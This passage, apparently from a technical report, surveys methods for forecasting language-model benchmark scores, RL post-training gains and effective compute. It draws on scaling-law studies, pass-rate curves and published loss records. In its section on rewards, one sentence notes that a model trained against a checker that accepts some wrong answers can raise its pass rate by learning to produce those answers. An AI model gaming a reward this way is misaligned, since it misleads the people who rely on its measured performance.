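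The 39% figure is the share of tasks whose scores fit one kind of curve, not the share of forecasts that came true. A task whose scores rise suddenly but in a regular S-shape counts as a failure. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) measures forecast error on 66 tasks. Logistic curves missed the scores by 3.56 points on average, while a neural network trained on other models' histories missed by 1.99. The study also concludes that no single simple formula covers every task, but the average errors it reports are modest.

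Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) show in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that a forecast's average error can conceal large differences between benchmarks. They used early checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, to forecast its scores after about 18 times as much training. Forecasts from loss had an average error of 5.9 points over ten benchmarks, but the error was 0.1 points on the easy version of ARC, a science exam, and 13.1 on the hard version. Forecasts from compute had a similar average error, 5.5 points, but failed on different tasks. On HellaSwag, the loss and compute curves both fitted the early checkpoints well but missed the later score by about 10 points.

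Patel and colleagues cut the average error to 2.4 points by using measures tailored to each task, such as how often the model's top guesses include the next token of an expert's written solution. They forecast performance later in the same training run, so their result doesn't show that the method can predict a large model's performance from smaller models.

### How wrong answers make multiple-choice scores hard to predict

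*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. A model's loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability it gives that answer, while its score depends on whether that probability is higher than those it gives the few wrong options in the question.

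In the invented example below, a larger model assigns five times as much probability to the correct answer as a smaller model does, but gets the question wrong.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the other two answers together | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
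| Result | Right | Wrong |

The calculation has three steps. The first turns the loss on the correct answer into a probability, p = e^(−loss), which keeps the models in the same order. The second divides that probability by the total for all the available answers:

share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong₁) + p(wrong₂) + p(wrong₃)]

This step depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which may rise or fall with scale. The last step marks the question right only if the correct answer has the largest share, so a tiny change in share can flip the result.

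Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step in calculating a benchmark score weakened its correlation with training compute, using twelve benchmarks and five model families. They calculated the correlation separately for each question across the models in a family. On the hard version of ARC, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 using the log-probability of the correct answer. Dividing that answer's probability by the total probability of the available answers reduced this share to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for well-placed probabilities, did not restore the correlation because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

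A planner could in principle also forecast the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities vary with compute in ways that might make them predictable. The correlations they report are for individual questions, though, and a benchmark's total score is steadier because many of the changes between right and wrong answers cancel out.

### How far direct forecasts have reached

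Krajewski's group makes the strongest case that planners can forecast benchmark scores. The researchers ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the direct formula to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

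A more flexible formula that lets the trend bend once had an average error of 2.5 points. In a separate comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct formula and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. Because loss and score were closely related in the pilots, the researchers attribute the two-step method's larger errors to errors compounding across the two steps.

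These results conflict less with the 39% figure than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and fitted each curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They also trained on a mixture that included mathematics and code. When they trained on C4 alone, mathematics and code scores stayed at chance, and only eight tasks rose more than 10 points above chance. The formula works well for tasks that pilot models have already begun to learn from suitable data.

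But a ratio of 6.7 is very small for an investment decision. The largest run they predicted used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and Gopher's budget was 14 times that. A planner using the same pilots to forecast a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the Llama 3 budget given earlier, would have to extrapolate by a factor of more than 6,000. Keeping the ratio to 6.7 would require a pilot with 15% of the full run's compute. At the costs Czech and colleagues used, that pilot alone would cost about $3 million.

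Suppose the largest pilot scores 20% and α is 0.20, give or take 0.02. The formula then predicts a score between 32% and 35% at 6.7 times the compute, and between 50% and 56% at 100 times the compute. These ranges include only the uncertainty in α. Over a long extrapolation, the greater risk is that the curve has the wrong shape.

Forecasts across larger increases in compute have sometimes succeeded. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

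### The dispute over emergent abilities

Scores that stay near zero in every pilot run are the hardest to forecast. In 2022 some researchers called the abilities behind such scores emergent, meaning that they were absent in small models, appeared in large ones and could not be predicted by extending the trend. Others replied that the jumps in score came from how the answers were graded.

Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy therefore looks like a sudden jump in task performance when only fully correct answers are scored as successes.

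Smoother measures, such as partial credit, flatten some jumps in task performance but not all of them, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the jumps that remain. In its experiments on grammar, multiple-choice questions and handling longer inputs, runs that differed only in their random seed could split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The chance of learning the task rose gradually with scale, but any one series of models could still improve suddenly. This happened even when the researchers measured loss, so the scoring rule alone cannot explain the jumps.

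A planner may therefore be able to forecast the chance of success even when the result of a single run is uncertain, but this requires several runs with different random seeds at each size.

When pilot models score near zero, planners can fit the curve only to models that score above chance, which leaves fewer data points. They can also use the probability of the correct answer, but that again has to be converted to accuracy. A third option is to let the model try each problem many times, which can take too much compute when successes are rare.

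van Adrichem and colleagues instead make the benchmark easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger "teacher" model influence its choice of tokens, and call the amount of help H. Above a minimum score, they fit one surface to all the pilots at all levels of help:

score = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀)/(1 + e^(−(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)))

Small models that fail unaided can succeed when given hints, so their results help estimate the slope. Setting H, the amount of help, to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. Using a teacher and pilot runs of at most 10^20 FLOP, the method predicted the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score to within 3 points, although that model used 1,000 times as much compute. The standard curve missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

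Here too, adding seeds reduced the error. The teacher method's average error over nine sets of pilots was 3.3 points with several seeds at most budgets, compared with 10.2 with only the original seeds. Delphi was also the only one of the five model families studied that was designed for fitting scaling laws. The method needs reliable worked solutions, which may not exist for a new ability at the frontier.

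### Observational scaling laws

A planner with few pilots can also learn from models that other developers have released. Training compute is a poor common scale for such models because some recipes use it far more efficiently than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore place models on a scale derived from their standard benchmark scores. For a model m in family f they assume

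S_m = θ_f log C_m + ν_f

score on a new task = σ(w·S_m + c)

S_m is a short list of general capability scores, w and c are constants fitted for the task, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how well a model family turns compute into capability, and they differ widely between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised the main capability score by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT.

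Ruan and colleagues tested whether curves fitted to weaker models could forecast the performance of stronger ones on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. The root mean square error on two-digit multiplication was about 10 points, compared with 35 when they used compute alone. On questions in Persian, it was about 6 points compared with 14. With many models close together in ability, the supposed jumps became steep but continuous curves. They also registered forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, with good results.

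A model's benchmark scores exist only after training, so someone deciding whether to fund a run still has to forecast S_m from compute, using the constants for their own model family. Observational laws are more useful for predicting how a trained model will do on a test nobody has run yet. For example, they forecast GPT-4's results as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, from those of weaker models. But the test sets for those forecasts contained only one or two models.

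### The best score attainable at a given compute

Public models can also show how high scores have reached at each level of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for thousands of open-weight models after post-training, the further training that makes a pretrained model usable as a product. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against log-compute, with 98% of the models falling below it. They divided the main set into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next.

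The limit was stable on four benchmarks: BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) and MUSR (reasoning about stories). On these, the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models exceeded the limit on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

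That 2% is a share of models, so it is a poor measure of how far off the curve is in benchmark scores. If the curve were far too high, every model would fall below it, and the share would still miss its target by only 2 percentage points. Each test also covered only the next period and stayed within the range of compute already covered, so none involved forecasting a larger run. In a longer and more reassuring check, Zhang and colleagues evaluated another 2,400 models released up to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best results, with the main exceptions again on MATH Level 5.

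For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, the estimated attainable scores are 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH Level 5. The MATH estimate is out of date. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, and in a separate fit by model size and date, the attainable MATH score for a model of that size rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The attainable MMLU-Pro score for that size rose from 15% to 52%, probably in part because later developers used more training text.

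A planner can use the stable limits to reject an unrealistic target. They are poor forecasts of what a particular developer will achieve, because they are set so that only about one model in fifty exceeds them.

### Why averages are easier to forecast

Averaging removes errors that differ from task to task. If forecasts for m benchmarks each have a typical error of s, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

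s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If the forecasts for twelve benchmarks each have an error of 6 points, and the correlation between any two errors is 0.2, the error in the forecast average is 3.1 points. It would be 1.7 if the errors were independent. Adding benchmarks reduces the error only up to a point, because an error that affects them all, such as a bad loss forecast, does not average out.

More compute mainly improves the general ability that benchmarks share. Ruan and colleagues found that one general component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores across eight benchmarks, and three components together explained about 97%. Within each model family, the general component rose almost linearly with log-compute. Zhang and colleagues also found that three components explained about 95% of the variation on their benchmarks, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Performance on a single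 task depends partly on the other components, which more compute may not improve.

Averaging across tasks also smooths out sudden rises on individual tasks when they occur at different scales. Gadre's group, whose data produced the 39% figure, reported that the average error across tasks followed a nearly straight line on suitable axes. However, the planner has to choose the benchmarks in advance, because picking them afterwards makes almost any forecast look good. The average also moves less as more of its benchmarks approach their ceilings.

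### What a planner may promise

Loss is the result a planner can predict most confidently, to within about 1% at 100 times the compute of well-tuned pilot runs. *Universal scaling law* (2026) predicted the final loss of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, to within 0.3%, extrapolating by a factor of about 130, though its fit included three early checkpoints from that run. Accuracy also depends on the forecasting method. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that a plain Chinchilla formula missed the loss of the larger Delphi runs by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018.

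For an aggregate score, the planner should promise a range several points wide on a fixed list of benchmarks, preferably for a run that uses no more than about ten times the pilot compute. There is good evidence that average scores follow smooth curves, but much less evidence that those curves can be extrapolated to 100 times the pilot compute.

A planner should promise a specific ability only if the pilot runs already score clearly above chance on it, include several seeds, and are within a factor of ten of the planned run. The Delphi forecast for GSM8K failed at a factor of ten because nearly all its pilots still scored close to zero. When the pilots don't meet these conditions, the planner should instead give a probability of success and set a date during training to check the forecast.

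## Forecasting the returns to reinforcement learning

A forecast that covers only pretraining leaves out a growing share of training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI raised RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has disclosed that RL for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining its base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

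The research firm SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, a forecast based only on pretraining would have predicted no gain over about 18 months of flagship releases. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had turned to post-training.

### Pass rate against RL compute

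In the RL that most of these studies cover, a model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 maths problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt each one 16 times and recorded the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeeded. Forecasters plot this pass rate against RL compute, much as they plot loss against compute in pretraining.

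Papers usually report RL compute in GPU-hours, which convert to FLOP at a different rate than in pretraining. Most of the chips in an RL run generate text instead of updating the model (64 out of 80 in Khatri's standard set-up), and generating text uses less of a chip's capacity than updating the model does. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip does half as much arithmetic in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining.

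### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (This A and B have nothing to do with the constants in Chinchilla's formula.)

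The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unstable first 1,500, and estimated a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. They then trained for another 50,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate followed the curve closely. A forecast for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, was also accurate when they extended it from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way.

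These are good forecasts over short distances. The extrapolation ratios are 2 and 2.8, compared with about 300 for the Delphi loss forecast, and each forecast covers the rest of a run already under way. None of them uses a small pilot run to predict a large run on a different model. Forecasting also gets easier as a run nears its ceiling, because performance changes little from there.

The study's comparison of recipes may be more useful to a planner. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. Most other choices mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. A planner who picks the recipe with the best score after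 a few thousand hours may therefore pick one that levels off too low.

Small runs can also mislead about individual settings. *IsoCompute Playbook* found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget before levelling off. However, Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts when they kept the total batch size fixed.

### How the ceiling changes the budget

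Suppose a run starts at a pass rate of 30% and follows Khatri's curve with a ceiling of 65%, a B of 1.7 and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours. The planner has measured the pass rate at 20,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours and is considering ten times as much compute. A power law that approaches 100% also passes through both measurements, as does a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which adds the same number of percentage points with every doubling of compute.

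| GPU-hours | S-curve | Power law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 56.8% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| 40,000 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 80,000 | 64.0% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| 400,000 | 64.9% | 75.2% | 79.3% |

If performance follows the power law, another 360,000 GPU-hours would add 13 points, and the planner only has to decide whether that gain justifies the compute. If it follows the S-curve, the same GPU-hours would add 3 points, and no amount of compute would add much more. The compute would then be better used on a larger base model, longer outputs or a better training recipe, any of which might raise the ceiling.

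Khatri and colleagues show that a planner could have made a similar mistake. When they fitted a power law to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, the estimated ceiling was 1.0. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours changed the estimate to 0.74, while the S-curve gave 0.645 with or without those hours. Far above C_mid, the S-curve becomes a power law, so the two differ mainly in the forecasts they give from early data.

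A short run may not show whether gains will follow an S-curve or a straight line. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, scores in a run on maths problems alone stayed closer to the straight line. Scores in a run on maths and code bent towards a ceiling, and the straight line overestimated them by a growing margin. Meta has reported straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model, but that alone cannot show that its RL has no ceiling.

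The safest course is to fit both curves, treat the gap between them as the uncertainty, and commit compute one doubling at a time.

### Forecasting from the pretrained model

A planner also needs to know what RL will achieve on a model that does not exist yet. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, which is cheap enough to repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on worked examples. For four of the sizes, they ran RL on chess puzzles from 36 different starting points. Because most of their runs stopped well short of a ceiling, they used the straight-line form:

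R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the pass rate a model with that loss reaches at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens D and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N.

Pretraining loss predicted the ranking of the models' results after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the lowest reference level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest. The loss forecast from the earlier steps can therefore be used in the RL forecast. When Shen and colleagues combined their law with a Chinchilla-style loss formula, the best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Those percentages come from tiny chess models and don't show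 how to split a frontier budget. The link between pretraining loss and results after RL has slightly wider support, because it also appeared across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths text.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar result for ordinary language models. In RL on more than 50,000 maths problems with Qwen2.5 models, coefficients fitted to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. That model is only 2.25 times the size of the largest one used in the fit. The paper's formula is a power law without a separate ceiling, which conflicts with Khatri's. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) presents the two together as "a reading device rather than a universal law", and the evidence so far supports little more than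 that.

### Other tasks and other rewards

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems, while Cheng and colleagues also tested theirs on other subjects. At up to about twice the compute used to fit them, the forecasts were reliable for maths and average scores but much less so for coding and planning. The effects of training also depended on the base model. Training on the same 48,000 maths problems improved the maths scores of both Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse.

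The ceiling also depends on how many attempts the model gets. After RL, Cheng's models often solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries than before training. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL on maths raised both first-try success, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 tries, from 34% to 51%. A curve fitted to first-try scores is therefore a poor guide to how well a product will perform if it can generate many answers and check them.

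All these training runs rewarded answers that a program could check. If the program accepts some wrong answers, the pass rate can rise because the model learns to produce them, without getting better at the task. For work that a person or another model has to judge, the curve measures agreement with that judge. None of these studies estimates how much an imperfect reward changes the ceiling, and a shortage of suitable training tasks could lower it too. A developer training a model for legal work, for example, can use the shape of Khatri's curve but has to measure the ceiling for that work.

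### Whether RL has become too expensive

Even if the scaling curve is right, the next improvement may require too much compute. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One shows the effect of more RL training, and the other shows the effect of more inference compute, which the model uses while answering. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that RL needs a 10,000-fold increase to match what inference achieves with a 100-fold increase. The scores he reads off the o1 and o3 charts imply something nearer 4,000 to 7,000, so his figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

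Ord thinks RL is inefficient because the model gets feedback only once per long attempt, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. Scaling RL added little to total compute at first because it started so small. When RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining budget. In xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, RL compute appeared to have already caught up with pretraining, and at that point another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that gains equal to one full GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute. Further progress would then have to come mostly from inference, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

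Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL gains come largely with longer outputs but disputes two other parts of the argument:

- The evidence on RL is thin, and better methods can steepen the slope. In Khatri's comparison, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, though at far less compute than o1 or o3 used.
- The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may flatter the smaller, cheaper models behind this trend.

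Epoch AI also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* had largely dealt with this in a version from November 2025, which reproduces a labelled chart that confirms the hundredfold range. That version also allows for another 10- or 100-fold of cheap RL scaling, up from 10-fold in the first version.

The point about slope weakens Ord's estimates the most. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold steps, which would cut his 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold and his million-fold increase to a thousand-fold. But once RL takes half of the budget, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total budget by 5.5 whatever the slope. Better methods change only how much improvement that increase produces.

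Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, which is that a model does not become less competitive when it uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long. The trend to watch is therefore the model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. Redwood Research illustrates this with invented curves and only suspects that most progress in 2025 left that share unchanged.

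### Agents that improve while they work

The return on inference depends on what a model does with the extra time. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, measures how much AI agents improve over long stretches of work. Its 134 tasks include software engineering, scientific analysis and formal proofs. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. They could run tests as they worked, and a separate judge scored their submissions. Including some longer runs, the data cover about 38,000 hours. The agents learned from feedback and from their own notes and files, with no further training, so the horizontal axis is working time rather than RL compute.

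Averaged over all tasks, each model's best score so far followed

S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

which is Khatri's curve starting from zero, with hours in place of compute. It explained at least 99.7% of the variation for every model. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point.

Some of that smoothness comes from the method, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging hides the long plateaus and sudden jumps on single tasks. The results are still strong evidence that returns diminish within a run. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but only 0.4 in the last two. The evidence for this particular formula is weak, because other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with errors of 0.40 points against its 0.39. A straight line in log time had an error of 0.72.

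Experience improved Opus 4.8's results by more than extra chances to get lucky would explain. On 17 tasks, the model scored 43.0 after one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts.

Extra time did not make up for a weaker model. The Chinese models GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 37.4 and 31.0 after 12 hours, less than the 39.0 that Opus 4.8 scored after two. Opus reached 51.3 after 12 hours. Its larger context window explains only part of its lead at 12 hours, since a separate test found that this was worth four to six points.

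*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed doubles about every three months across successive models. Chen (2026), in *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, wrongly attributes the doubling to agents interacting with their environments for longer. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, the gain over two hours rose roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. This fast progress came during the months when Ord expected cheap RL scaling to run out, but a comparison of released models cannot show how much of it came from more RL compute and how much from better methods.

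## Separating the effect of compute from the effect of better methods

A forecast for next year can be wrong even if the scaling law behind it is right, because the law describes one training method and developers keep changing theirs. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, the best models without a reasoning stage gained about 6 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-4o, which scored 128.8 in May 2024, would have given a best score of about 140 by April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 that month. The error of 21 points is as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A loss curve fitted to GPT-4o's training method could still have been accurate for another model trained the same way, but OpenAI had changed its methods.

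### Effective compute

The formula for effective compute, which credits a run for better methods since a reference date, is

C_eff = C × g^t

C is the training compute actually used, g is the yearly gain from better methods and t is the number of years since the reference date. Using C_eff in place of C in the loss curve gives

L = E + K/C_eff^a

The table gives a one-year example for a developer whose last run used 10^25 FLOP. The calculation uses a sixfold yearly gain and the exponent of 0.178 from the re-fitted Chinchilla formula.

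| Next run | Training compute | Effective compute | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, three times the compute | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 18% |
| New method, same compute | 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 27% |
| New method, three times the compute | 3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 40% |

A planner who applied last year's curve to the tripled budget would forecast an 18% cut in loss, but the actual cut was 40%. Achieving a 40% cut with the old method would take 18 times the original compute.

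This error is small for a run that starts soon after its pilots and uses the same recipe, since the pilots already use current methods. It becomes serious when someone forecasts the results of a competitor, the whole field or a run two years away. The table also makes two assumptions that look doubtful, namely that the entire gain shows up in pretraining loss and that it is equally large at every scale.

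### Where the sixfold figure comes from

The estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts from test scores alone. Its researchers, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best capability rises by 0.55 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

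The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the researchers can add compute afterwards and estimate how much less of it later models needed for the same capability. Their estimate, a sixfold efficiency gain each year, is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why the figure is uncertain. Suppose that

capability = p × log₁₀(C) + q × t + constant

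Here p is the gain from ten times the compute with fixed methods, and q is the yearly gain from better methods with fixed compute. The compute needed for a given capability then falls each year by a factor of

g = 10^(q/p)

Compute has grown and methods have improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The ECI of the best reasoning models rises by about 14 points a year. Suppose, for illustration, that their training compute grows fourfold a year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points (p = 10), compute growth accounts for about 6 of the 14 points and better methods for the other 8, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6 each year (g ≈ 6). If p is 13, g is about 3, and if p is 8, g is about 14. Families of models trained with one recipe at several sizes help to narrow down p, but few frontier developers publish them.

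The compute figures are uncertain too, because outsiders have to estimate them for most leading models. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling law paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Such overestimates make better methods look less important than they are. If the last models in a two-year comparison used only a third of the compute outsiders estimated, an apparent sixfold yearly gain from better methods would really be about tenfold.

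The sixfold figure also covers far more than pretraining. Anything that raises scores without raising training compute counts as a better method, including longer reasoning when the model answers. A planner who uses the figure in a formula for pretraining loss, as in the table above, will probably forecast too large a drop in loss.

### Two published loss records

Two leading developers published their pretraining losses in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that training better predictors of text drives most AI progress and that other techniques mainly make use of those predictors. He released the loss, or log-perplexity, of OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining but before RL) since GPT-3.5.

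Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed this record of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All 13 were tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. They fitted two joined straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. With so few models, the ratio depends on the method, and METR gives a range from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

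Kaplan published Anthropic's record on December 4. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), it runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

OpenAI and Anthropic test on different code, so we can compare how fast their losses fell but not the losses themselves. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

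Both records plot loss against date, so neither is a scaling law, and a drop in loss can come from a larger run or a better method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart but wanted the same losses plotted against training compute, which a planner would need.

Anthropic's Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far less, according to 机器之心. Llama 3's compute budget in 2024 was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of these Claude models used less than 2.7 times as much compute. On the ECI, the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 129.0 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Fable 5 may have used more than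 10^26 FLOP, but Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, still scored 155.9.

### From a fall in loss to a gain in effective compute

Converting OpenAI's record into effective compute requires the irreducible loss of its test code, which nobody has published. The calculation below starts from a loss of 0.90 and uses the exponent of 0.178, which comes from ordinary text and may be wrong for code.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute at 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
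|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 16 times |

The recent rate could therefore mean that compute and methods together yield a gain of anywhere from threefold to sixteenfold a year. The earlier rate is easier to interpret. Under all three floors, OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining grew by less than the sixfold yearly estimate would predict for half a year, although its models improved quickly in those years.

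The measurements have weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

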